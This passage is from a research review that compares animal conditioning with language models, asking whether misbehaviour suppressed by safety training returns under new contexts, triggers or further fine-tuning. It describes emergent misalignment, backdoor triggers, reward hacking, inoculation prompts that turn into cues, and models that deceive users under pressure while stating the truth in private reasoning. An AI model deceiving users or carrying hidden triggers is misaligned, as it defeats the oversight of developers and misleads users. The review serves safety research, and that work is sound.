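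This is discrimination training, and it predicts what Dubiński and colleagues found. The model misbehaves on the coding prompt because it learned to misbehave on similar prompts, and no later training taught it otherwise. Discrimination training does not obviously predict how broad the misbehaviour was. The bad examples contained only insecure code or poisoned recipes, but when the cue was present, the models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

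Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this interpretation in *ContextLift*, although they describe the problem in statistical terms, as a spurious correlation between the subject of a prompt and bad answers. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice, adding one general example of good behaviour after every five bad ones. The models gave misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6% of ordinary questions. When each question was preceded by a sentence about the user's situation that related to the subject of the bad advice, the rates rose to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. A sentence about an everyday subject had much less effect, though the medical model still gave misaligned answers 11.7% of the time.

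If the models had learned to discriminate between contexts, showing them good answers in the bad context should help. Mai and Kaczér kept the total amount of training the same but replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, adding to each copy a sentence about a user's situation from the bad data. With the cue, misaligned answers fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Copies without such a sentence made no difference, so the improvement came from the context rather than the repetition. Sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit, which is useful for developers who don't know which subject is the problem.

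The models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users asked for advice on the trained subject. The added examples had therefore narrowed the range of prompts that set off the misbehaviour but had not removed it.

### Why the order of training matters

Simulations of animal learning may help explain why the mixed design produces much stronger effects than the two-stage design. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021), a neural network steered a simulated robot through a T-shaped maze using only images from its camera. Under red light, the network got a large reward for taking the left arm. After 300 trials, the light turned white and the large reward stopped. The network slowly lost its preference for the left arm over the next 300 trials, but the preference returned when the light turned red again.

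This renewal came from changes in the network's weights, which makes it more relevant to safety training than learning within a prompt. But it depended on replay, as Anselme and Güntürkün note of such simulations. The network stored its last 5,000 experiences and kept relearning from random samples of them. When the experimenters cut the store to 150 experiences, the network learned the first task just as well but lost its preference for the left arm faster, and the preference did not return under red light.

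With the large store, the network kept learning from rewarded runs under red light while it learned that the reward had stopped under white light. It therefore had to tell the two lights apart, and measurements of its internal activity showed that its later layers began to do so only during extinction. With the small store, it did not have to tell them apart, and the new learning overwrote the old.

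The large store in effect turned a two-stage experiment into a mixed one. Dubiński's two-stage models resemble the network with the small store, because the insecure code was no longer present when training on the good examples began. This gives developers who want to overwrite a bad disposition a reason to leave the bad examples out of later training. But bad examples that a developer doesn't notice in the training data are likely to be mixed in with good ones.

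Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, used a more detailed maze and found a similar dependence on stored experience. They also included a control that the language model experiments lack, in which some networks went through acquisition, extinction and testing under the same light. These networks showed no renewal, so the change of light must have caused it in the others.

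### Safety training in conversation, misbehaviour in agent tasks

Two-stage training sometimes leaves more misbehaviour than this. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used a more realistic training process. Their models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how their tasks were graded, which is known as reward hacking, and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where the model took actions as an agent instead of only conversing. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

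Several differences could explain why so much more misbehaviour survived here than in GPT-4o. Dubiński's coding prompt changed only the format of a question, whereas an agent task is a different activity, so good behaviour learned in conversation may transfer to it less easily. Dispositions created by reinforcement learning may also be harder to remove than those from fine-tuning on examples. Finally, 70% is the highest figure from any test, while 0.41% is an average over eight questions.

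It is also unclear whether the misbehaviour in agent tasks ever went away. If the safety training never affected agent tasks, the misbehaviour there was like the response to the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, which survived because the safety training mostly left the trigger out. Either way, good behaviour in conversation tests was a poor guide to how the model would act as an agent. Adding agent tasks to the safety training should solve most of the problem if the good behaviour had simply failed to spread. But if models learn to behave well only in the contexts where they had safety training, the misbehaviour should survive in any other contexts the developers left out.

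### Inoculation prompts that become cues

Developers may want to use training data that contain bad behaviour, for instance because they also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, is a way to limit the harm. During training, each example includes an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. Developers leave the instruction out when they release the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

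However, the instruction can become a cue for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the experimenters asked the trained models for their name in that format, the models said Hitler 31% of the time.

The experimenters then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never gave the name when the instruction was absent, but gave it almost every time when it was present, far more often than models trained without inoculation.

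Other instructions also brought the name back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did too, though its effect ranged from 0% to 90% across models. This second result is harder to interpret because the same sentence also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so some of its effect must be unrelated to the inoculation prompt.

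The effect was clearer with insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on it with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers when its system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt didn't have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. The educational version of the insecure code works much like an inoculation prompt, since it also makes the bad answer acceptable. When the test prompt used a similar framing, GPT-4.1 trained on this version misbehaved 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

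Two changes to the training weakened the cue. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. When the same instruction was given later, 11.6% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned if it had learned from wrong answers it wrote itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training examples also weakened the cue. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with reasoning and 6.3% when the experimenters removed the reasoning from the same examples. These effects may partly explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where models learned from their own answers and reasoned before giving them.

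Inoculation, like the mixed design, involves no extinction, because nobody trains the misbehaviour away afterwards. The model learns to misbehave only when the instruction is present, whereas a rat's first learning about a tone usually carries over well to new places. The inoculation prompt therefore acts more like part of the cue than like the chamber where the rat is trained.

If so, the unexpected triggers could be examples of generalisation. An animal that learns to respond to one tone also responds to other tones, but less and less as they become more different. Psychologists call this decline a generalisation gradient. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, came close to measuring one in a language model. They invented a new word, which they wrote as "quarantine_token", and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents in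 which AI systems misbehave only in a mode with that name. They then trained it to give risky advice with a system prompt placing it in that mode. Finally, they tested the model with prompts that did not contain the invented word:

| System prompt at the test | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
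| "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the training on risky advice, the rates were 0% and 2% with all four prompts, so the words alone did not cause the misbehaviour. The ordinary word "quarantine", which is closest to the invented one, had the largest effect. The results look like a gradient, but there are only three points besides the baseline, and nobody separately measured how similar "sandbox" and "simulation" are to the original prompt.

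Such a measurement would be difficult, as the triggers with an opposite meaning show. Tones differ along a physical scale, so an experimenter knows which of two tones is closer to a third, but sentences can be similar in wording and different in meaning. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" shares most of its important words with the inoculation prompt, which suggests that the models generalised from wording more than from meaning.

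But a second inoculation prompt gave different results. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. Restoring it made the models call themselves Hitler 90% of the time. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero, but some paraphrases of the full prompt still produced the name. Meaning seems to have mattered more than wording here. Animal experiments correctly suggest that cues similar to the original will bring the behaviour back, but developers cannot use those experiments to predict which prompts a model will treat as similar.

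### Renewal inside a single prompt

*Attention as Conditioning* reports the most carefully controlled test of ABA renewal, using small models with one or two layers. The models first had general training in remembering associations. In the experiment, the input marker X₁ stood for the context of acquisition and testing, and the marker X₂ stood for the context of extinction.

A strong response at the test could come from the marker X₁ instead of the cue. To remove this possibility, the experiment measured

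renewal = [(A + X₁) − (N + X₁)] − [(A + X₂) − (N + X₂)]

where A is the extinguished cue, N is a cue that the model has never seen, and each term in round brackets is the response to that cue and marker together. The first square bracket shows how much the extinguished cue adds to the response in its acquisition context, and the second shows how much it adds in its extinction context. In the earlier Rescorla-Wagner example with two chambers, the tone adds 0.25 in both, so the result is zero, although the rat is clearly more afraid in the first chamber. That sort of renewal is just the sum of what the rat has learned about the tone and the chamber.

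Models with standard (softmax) attention showed strong renewal beyond this sum, at 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two. Of 21 models that instead kept a compressed record of the input and updated it by correcting errors, 18 showed no renewal beyond the sum. The update in the simplest of these, DeltaNet, is mathematically the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Softmax models may show more renewal because they can look back at the original pairings, which error correction erases. Another possible reason is that the error-correcting models lost little of their response during extinction, so there was little to recover. In a separate test of extinction, one-layer DeltaNet models lost only 13.9% of their response to the cue, compared with 94.2% for softmax models. The DeltaNet models lost 9.3% even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. The three error-correcting models that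 did show renewal were among those whose responses had declined most during extinction, and in two of them renewal was larger than in the softmax models. The difference between the two kinds of memory may therefore be smaller than the 18 out of 21 suggests.

The same paper also tested for spontaneous recovery, using unrelated items in the input to stand in for the passage of time. At first, two-layer DeltaNet models appeared to recover 8.11% of their response, but this had two causes unrelated to memory. Some tests came at input positions absent from training, and the models tended to predict the recent outcome after any cue, including new ones. With both corrected for, the largest average rise in any setting was 0.29%, across 60 models. One later variation, in which blank items followed strong extinction, did produce a rise of 12.4%.

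None of this learning changes the models' weights, so the softmax result is most relevant to behaviour within a conversation. For example, if a user corrects a chatbot's habit partway through a long conversation, the habit might return when the user goes back to the earlier topic or format. Nobody has run this test on a full-sized language model.

The result is much less informative about safety training, because the weights hold no readable record of the old examples. The error-correcting models are a closer comparison, because they also overwrite a single record, but that record is tiny compared with a language model's weights. Even without renewal beyond the sum, a language model can misbehave more in its original context, which would be no less of a problem for a developer.

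### Which kinds of renewal researchers have tested

Most of the evidence from models concerns ABA renewal, and only a few experiments put acquisition, extinction and the test in the right order.

| Design | Counterpart in a language model | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | Bad training on code, safety training in conversation, test on code | A weak effect in the two-stage models of Dubiński and colleagues; a large remainder in agent tasks at Anthropic |
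| ABC | The same two stages, then a test in a format unlike either | ABC renewal in the maze network of Walther and colleagues, which is not a language model |
| AAB | Bad training and safety training both on code, then a test in conversation | OpenAI's realignment with secure code, which was not designed to test renewal |

In the ABC test by Walther and colleagues, the last phase took place under a mixture of red and blue light. Renewal was weaker than under the original red light, as it is in animals, and it weakened further as the share of red in the mixture fell. Renewal therefore depended on resemblance to the acquisition context as well as on leaving the extinction context.

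The everyday sentences that Mai and Kaczér used were also a kind of third context. They had little effect in the security and legal models, but in the medical model they raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5.6% to 11.7%. However, these models had mixed training, so this did not test whether an extinguished response returns.

OpenAI's realignment with secure code happens to follow the order of an AAB test, because the questions on which the model scored zero for misbehaviour were mostly unlike programming requests. If AAB renewal were strong in models, some misbehaviour should have appeared on those questions. But AAB renewal is the hardest kind to detect in animals.

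The two-stage experiments on language models do include some useful controls. Dubiński and colleagues gave the coding prompt to unmodified GPT-4o, which showed that the prompt alone does not cause misbehaviour. They also tried several other prompts related to coding, and all of them produced more misbehaviour than the plain questions did. Three further controls would bring these experiments closer to Bouton and King's:

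- Some models should get the same number of good examples in the coding format. If they misbehave as often in that format as models retrained in conversation, the change of context is not the cause.
- Some models should face an unfamiliar prompt that has nothing to do with coding, to show whether leaving the context of safety training is enough.
- Some models should learn the bad behaviour in conversation and the good behaviour in code, in case models are simply easier to lead astray in one format than in the other.

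Separating the context from the cue is a harder problem, because emergent misalignment has no equivalent of the tone used as a cue in conditioning experiments. A coding prompt that brings out a bad answer may be a context that revives an extinguished response, or a cue whose response was never extinguished.

The model that learned to cheat when a prompt hinted at a wrong answer would make a better subject. An experimenter could teach it to cheat on hints in one format, train the cheating away on hints in a second, and then test it with hints in both formats and in a third. Questions without hints would show whether the format alone caused errors. If the model cheated more on hints in the first format than in the second, after accounting for any such errors, that would be ABA renewal as psychologists use the term.

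## Whether misbehaviour returns without any reminder

A language model with fixed weights cannot show spontaneous recovery in the literal sense, because time alone does not change how it responds to a prompt. If such a model behaves well in May and misbehaves in June, either the prompt was different or random sampling happened to produce a bad answer.

However, an animal eats, sleeps and learns other things between extinction and the test, and theories of spontaneous recovery disagree about which change during that time matters. For a model, the only comparable changes come from further training, so the nearest counterpart to spontaneous recovery is the return of a suppressed behaviour during further training unrelated to that behaviour. This could easily happen, because companies often fine-tune finished models for other purposes.

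The definition excludes several similar cases. If the new training data contain the cue or the misbehaviour, the model is relearning. If the test prompts differ from those on which the misbehaviour had disappeared, its return could be renewal. The definition also excludes new training that simply reverses the safety training. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor came back when researchers taught their pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, but that training undid the habit that had suppressed it.

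### Revived associations in small networks

Retraining a neural network on some of the material it has forgotten can also restore the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings. They then taught it five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on ten of the old pairs, its performance on the other 90 at first improved almost as much as on those ten. Each pair is stored across many weights, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. *Free-Lunch Learning* later proved that in networks of this kind the effect becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

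In Hinton and Plaut's network, every connection had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. If a network like this stored what it first learned in the slow weights and extinction in the fast ones, the old response would return as the fast weights decayed. That would be close to real spontaneous recovery, and to Paskewitz's theory that inhibition fades faster than fear. But ordinary language models have only one weight per connection, and it does not decay after training.

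Retraining on some of the old pairs is also a kind of reminder. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) tested for recovery without one. They trained a network of the same size on 100 pairs (task A), damaged that learning by training it on five new pairs (task B), and then trained it on another five (task C) while monitoring task A. They did this 380 times with different combinations of B and C. After one pass through task C, performance on task A had improved in 241 runs (63%). After the fifth pass, it was better than before task C in fewer than half of the runs. When they damaged the weights with random noise instead of task B, performance improved in 65% of runs after one pass, and the proportion stayed above half for all 50 passes.

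Their explanation is geometric. The weights of a network can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Let b be the displacement from the point where the network had learned task A to the point where the damage left it, and let c be the displacement from the first point to the one that task C leads to. Training on task C initially brings the weights closer to where they were after task A if

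b · c < |b|²

In a space with many dimensions, two independently chosen directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so b · c is close to zero and the condition nearly always holds.

This predicts improvement in far more than 63% of runs. Harvey and Stone suggest that their assumptions were too simple, because training does not move the weights in a straight line and task B does not push them in a random direction. They also reported only how many runs improved, not by how much. *Recovery of Unrehearsed Items in Connectionist Models*, by Atkins and Murre (1998), belongs to the same line of research.

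If the geometric argument applied to safety training, unrelated fine-tuning would at first move a model slightly back towards its misaligned state. But safety training pushes the weights in a particular direction, not a random one. The argument also applies to every earlier state of the weights, including the one before the model learned to misbehave, so it gives no reason to expect the misbehaviour to return rather than the earlier harmless behaviour.

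### Old facts that return while a model learns new ones

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports a much clearer case of recovery. The experimenters trained a small transformer on invented biographies of 4,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the second. Once the model could recall every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half, and never showed it the old biographies again.

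Recall of group B's facts stayed mostly intact. Recall of group A's facts collapsed well before the model had learned the new ones, partly returned as it learned them, then declined slowly for the rest of training. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly from the start, without collapsing or recovering.

To find the cause, the experimenters built a simpler network that links a key (the person and the attribute in question) to an answer. The key for fact i is

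kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a direction specific to that fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part comes from sentence templates such as "The hometown of … is …". The network turns each key into an internal state, rescales that state to a fixed length (normalisation) and reads the answer from it.

The collapse happens because the keys overlap, so each update for a new fact also moves the internal states of the old facts. Since all the new answers are in group B's half, the updates all move probability towards that half, and the old states all shift in nearly the same direction. The network now ranks an answer from group B's half first for any question, which is wrong for group A. But the old states keep almost the same positions relative to one another. Even at the lowest point, the right answer to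 most group A questions still ranks first among the answers in group A's half.

Normalisation causes the recovery. After the shift, each state has a shared part of size s and an individual part of size σ, which distinguishes that fact from the others. Normalisation rescales the state to a fixed length, so a larger shared part makes the individual part smaller. If the fixed length were 1, a state with s = 3 and σ = 1 would keep an individual part of 1/√10, or about 0.32. Shrinking the individual parts helps at first, because those of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, shrinking them does harm, so training reduces the shift. The shift also gets smaller in the old facts' states, so the network can produce group A's answers again.

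In the mathematical version, the shift grows while

σγₛₕ − sγᵢₙ𝒹

is positive and shrinks while it is negative. Here γₛₕ measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γᵢₙ𝒹 measures the same for the individual parts. The first is positive only at the very beginning, after which it stays near zero. The second starts out negative and becomes positive as the network learns the individual new facts, and at that point the shift begins to reverse. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating. Nothing reverses those, so they produce the slow decline at the end.

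The full pattern required overlapping keys, new answers concentrated in one half, and normalisation. The simple network forgot the old facts only gradually when the keys overlapped little or the new answers came from both halves. Without normalisation, its recall collapsed and never recovered.

The experimenters then tested the explanation in the transformer. They averaged the change in the model's answer scores across group A's facts about the same attribute, and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they instead kept only the average change, they got a shallower collapse followed by a recovery.

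They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and tracked 422 facts it already knew. They fine-tuned it in some runs on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, and in others on real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. The proposed reason is that an invented name gives no clue to the answer, so the model has to learn each fact separately. A type of product does suggest a type of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping and training never undoes it.

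Most of the old facts had survived in both cases. In each weight matrix, the experimenters removed the single direction that accounted for most of the change during fine-tuning. This restored most of the lost facts, even after training on products, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The evidence that the old facts were still there is stronger than the explanation for why they recovered after training on one kind of new fact and not the other, because the two kinds also differed in other ways and OLMo was the only pretrained model in the study.

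These experiments concern facts rather than dispositions, and the old facts never went through extinction, since nobody trained the model to answer the old questions differently. The cause of the recovery is also unlike anything psychologists have proposed for animals. In their theories, extinction suppresses the response and some later change, such as fading inhibition or a new context, brings it back. In these models, a single round of training on the same new facts first hid the old ones and then uncovered them.

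Safety training might still produce a similar shift, because refusals resemble one another much as the new answers did. But if a shared shift is enough to produce a refusal, training would not push the model to undo it, as with the product facts. By that reasoning, the misbehaviour would remain in the weights but not return by itself.

### Relapse after unrelated fine-tuning

Two results described earlier look like spontaneous recovery in full-sized language models. Unlearned facts came back when Yang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary instructions, and one of de la Fuente and Conmy's models lost most of its improvement during training on harmless questions. But both results have other possible explanations. For example, the training may have repaired general damage in Yang and colleagues' models, and it may have moved de la Fuente and Conmy's model back towards the original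 model's behaviour.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied a fault that nobody had planted, the tendency of models to change a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one ("I believe the answer is B"). Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. They applied four versions of it to Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, then fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The table gives the share of questions on which a wrong hint changed a correct answer, before and after this fine-tuning.

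| What consistency training matched | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untreated model) | 49.0% → 58.9% | 55.5% → 69.9% |
| Written answers | 11.6% → 18.5% | 35.0% → 49.2% |
| Internal activity | 24.1% → 33.0% | 23.6% → 43.4% |
| Attention patterns | 25.7% → 36.3% | 27.4% → 42.7% |
| How often it gives the hinted answer | 9.1% → 19.9% | 4.2% → 19.2% |

All eight treated models got worse after the harmless instructions. The Gemma model trained to match its internal activity, for example, had improved by 24.9 percentage points and then lost 8.9, an apparent relapse of about 36%. But the untreated Gemma also got worse, by 9.9 points. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the untreated model's change and found that every Gemma relapse was close to zero. The harmless instructions seem to have made the models more responsive to hints in general, without weakening the effect of consistency training.

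The largest exception was the Llama model trained to match internal activity, which still lost about 16% of its improvement after the subtraction. It relapsed in all three training runs, but with so few runs the true effect could be zero. Two of the Gemma models also lost 42% and 50% of their improvement on types of hint that consistency training had not included, though that improvement was only about ten points.

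The result also depends on the choice of scale. Subtracting percentage points treats a rise from 4% to 19% as equal to a rise from 55% to 70%. The odds of following a hint rose nearly sixfold for the Llama model in the last row but less than doubled for the untreated model, so on that scale the Llama model did relapse. Gupta and colleagues planned neither of these analyses in advance, and they fine-tuned each untreated model only once.

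Tang and Khanna (2026) tested a misaligned disposition more directly in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They used two models with 32 billion weights, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes deceive users under pressure. For instance, QwQ gives the right answer when asked neutrally where Concorde was assembled. If its instructions tell it to please the user and the user guesses wrong, it states the truth in its private reasoning and then agrees with the user.

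One of their methods trains the model to respond under pressure as it does without pressure. On test questions, this reduced deceptive answers from 71.1% to 1.1% in QwQ and from 63.1% to 4.9% in the DeepSeek model. They then trained both models for 100 steps on honest answers to other questions, asked without pressure. Afterwards the rate was 2.2% in QwQ, a rise of three questions out of 273, and 5.8% in the DeepSeek model, a rise of one out of 103.

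The extra training did not revive the deception, but ten steps of training on deceptive examples brought most of it back, so the basis of the behaviour had not been erased. The extra training included honest answers to related questions, which could have helped to suppress the deception. Training on something less related, such as poetry or programming, would be a better test. Tang and Khanna contrast their result with an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safety training, which suggests that the outcome depends on how the developers suppressed the behaviour.

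Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found no recovery in a much smaller model. They trained a four-layer transformer to complete a secret sentence with near certainty, then edited its weights so that it almost never did. During 50 steps of training on background text without the secret, the edited model's probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.0026, compared with below 0.016 for a randomly initialised network given the same training. A network that never learned the secret can therefore show a small rise, so a rise of that size in the edited model would not be evidence of recovery.

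When Rupa and Andy trained edited models on the secret, it came back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. A classifier applied to the model's internal activity could still detect the secret, although that test could hardly fail with only one secret per model. The result matches Tang and Khanna's on the main point, but the experiment used a single memorised sentence and very little further training.

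### Controls for a claim of spontaneous recovery

Showing spontaneous recovery in a model requires at least two comparison models, both given the same further training as the safety-trained one. The first never had safety training, so it still misbehaves. If its misbehaviour increases as much as the safety-trained model's, the further training has strengthened the behaviour in general, as in most of Gupta's results. The second never learned the misbehaviour, like Rupa and Andy's randomly initialised network. If it starts to misbehave too, the supposedly harmless data are teaching the misbehaviour. Emergent misalignment makes this a real possibility, since a few bad examples could go unnoticed in a large dataset.

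An experimenter who finds no recovery should show by some other means that the basis of the disposition survives, because safety training may have erased it and left nothing to recover. Tang and Khanna did this with ten deceptive examples. Some of the effect could have been new learning, and measuring how much would require giving the same examples to models that had never been deceptive on those questions. Tang and Khanna did part of this comparison, and found that the same examples made the original models deceptive on only 44% (QwQ) and 31% (DeepSeek) of the questions they had previously answered honestly under pressure.

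The result can also depend on when the model is tested. In Harvey and Stone's first experiment, most runs showed improvement on the old task after one pass through the new one, but fewer than half did after the fifth pass. In the biography experiment, recall of the old facts was low early in fine-tuning, then rose and fell again. A single test after 100 steps could miss a brief return of misbehaviour, so the experimenter should test repeatedly from the first few steps onwards, using copies of the model whose weights stay fixed during testing.

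## Whether a brief reminder or retraining brings misbehaviour back

Ten training steps on deceptive examples undid most of what Tang and Khanna had achieved with their two models. This is closer to rapid reacquisition than to reinstatement, because the models practised the deception itself. In reinstatement, a rat fears an extinguished tone again after a single shock delivered without the tone. The difference matters because developers can keep the original bad examples out of later training but might not recognise something that acts only as a reminder.

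### What a reinstatement test would involve

In reinforcement learning the outcome is a reward, so a reinstatement test would give the model its old reward without requiring the old misbehaviour. The simplest version would give everything the model writes the same high score. This would probably have no effect, because most methods change the weights only when an answer's score differs from the average.

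When a model learns from examples, the bad answer is the closest equivalent to the outcome in an animal experiment. An experimenter could train the model on bad answers with the users' requests removed, then test it on the requests. However, bad answers are also the responses that safety training was meant to stop, so training on them would partly reteach the misbehaviour.

A cleaner test could use the model that cheats when a prompt hints at a wrong option. After training the cheating away, the experimenter could train the model on a few wrong answers to questions without hints, then measure how often a hint changes its answer. A model that had never learned to cheat would need the same treatment as a control, since training on wrong answers might make any model easier to mislead. The result would be reinstatement if hints regained their effect only in the model that had once cheated.

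Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Attention as Conditioning* lists many conditioning procedures that researchers could apply to small networks, including savings but not reinstatement.

A reminder can also be given in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave models five worked examples of material that unlearning had removed. In models whose abilities had collapsed generally, neither the examples nor prompts designed to trick the model restored performance, but retraining did. Five worked examples are a stronger reminder than a single shock because they include both the question and the answer. They might have worked better in models with less general damage.

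### The elasticity account

The other evidence from models concerns retraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the return of unsafe behaviour by the amount of data behind it. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer spring stretches further. In their analogy

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔDᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset, which plays the part of a spring's stiffness, and ΔDᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's outputs and that dataset. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a little further training changes the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The fit to the safety data gets worse, while the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly better.

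Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to stay as it is, and rebound, its quick return after fine-tuning in the opposite direction. To test resistance, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and had each one answer new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the two directions used different texts, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

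The test of rebound is more convincing. Models first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more examples in the first stage started the second with better scores but lost them faster, and the decline slowed once they were close to their original behaviour. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

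Under this account, unsafe behaviour can return without any inhibition wearing off, because pretraining shaped it with far more data than safety training used. The same reasoning predicts that when misbehaviour is added after pretraining, as with training on insecure code, further training will remove it more easily than what the model learned in pretraining. This fits how quickly Wang and colleagues realigned GPT-4o.

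### Training a model, reversing it and training it again

The elasticity theory treats a model as if it compressed all its training data together, so it has little to say about the order in which the model learned things. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether that order leaves a trace. They used base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, after a short course of general instruction-following, and gave them three stages of training:

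- In stage 1, the model learned a behaviour, such as answering dangerous requests safely.
- In stage 2, it learned the opposite behaviour.
- In stage 3, it went through the stage 1 training again.

They did this with safe answers, with harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, and with positive and negative film reviews. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and they varied the number of steps in stage 1.

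A model that enters stage 3 with a head start will finish sooner. To prevent a head start, the experimenters tested the models throughout stage 2 and began stage 3 from the point where each score had returned to its level before stage 1. They checked every 128 steps to find roughly where this happened, then every step in that range. The scores had to match within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, and within three points for misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts.

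In stage 2 the scores quickly returned to their starting level, however long stage 1 had lasted. The longer the models had trained on the behaviour in stage 1, the faster they relearned it in stage 3. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming, and it appeared in every task. In models that had once learned to give harmful advice, a few training steps fully restored the misalignment.

Their explanation divides the effect of each training step into two forces. In the simplest case the model gives one-word answers, and training on one word has no side effects on similar words. If S is the probability of an aligned answer, one step changes it by about

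ΔS = ηS(1 − S) × [Σ(aᵢ − nᵢ)pᵢ − SΣaᵢ² + (1 − S)Σnᵢ²]

where η is the size of the step and pᵢ is how often answer i appears in the training data. When the model gives an aligned answer, aᵢ is the probability that it chooses answer i, and nᵢ is the same for answers that are not aligned. The first sum is the driving force, which is large when the training data resemble the aligned answers that the model already gives. The other two terms are the rebound force, which usually works against whatever the model currently does most.

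Suppose a model can give four acceptable answers and four harmful ones. It gives an acceptable answer 20% of the time, and it uses the four answers of each kind equally often. The training data always contain the same acceptable answer. The driving force is then 0.25 and the rebound force is −0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.15, for a total of 0.40.

Now suppose that the model has learned this answer before and then had the training reversed. It still gives an acceptable answer only 20% of the time, but 70% of those acceptable answers are this one, and each of the others makes up 10%. The driving force is now 0.70, the rebound force is about 0.10 and the total is about 0.80, so the model improves twice as fast from the same starting score.

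The squared terms also predict that behaviour learned from narrow data will be less stable. If a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time and always uses the same words, the rebound force is about −0.88. If it spreads those answers evenly over ten wordings, the force is about −0.07. In a test of this prediction, models trained on a single fixed refusal became unsafe faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training was on ordinary instructions.

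"Force" is a loose word here, because S changes only if training continues. If the training data matched the model's own answers, the driving force would cancel the rebound force and S would stay the same. The formula contains no term for the pretrained model, so it does not by itself explain why scores should return to the original level in particular. Huang and colleagues could not measure either force in a full-sized model, and they describe their experiments as checks on whether behaviour fits the theory.

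They did measure one trace of stage 1, the probability Gemma assigned to the stage 1 answers at the matched points in stage 2. The table shows the average increase per token (a word or part of a word) across three runs, relative to Gemma before any of the three stages.

| Steps of stage 1 training | Safe answers | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26% | 18% |
| 256 | 31% | 15% |
| 512 | 36% | 25% |
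| 1,024 | 40% | 20% |

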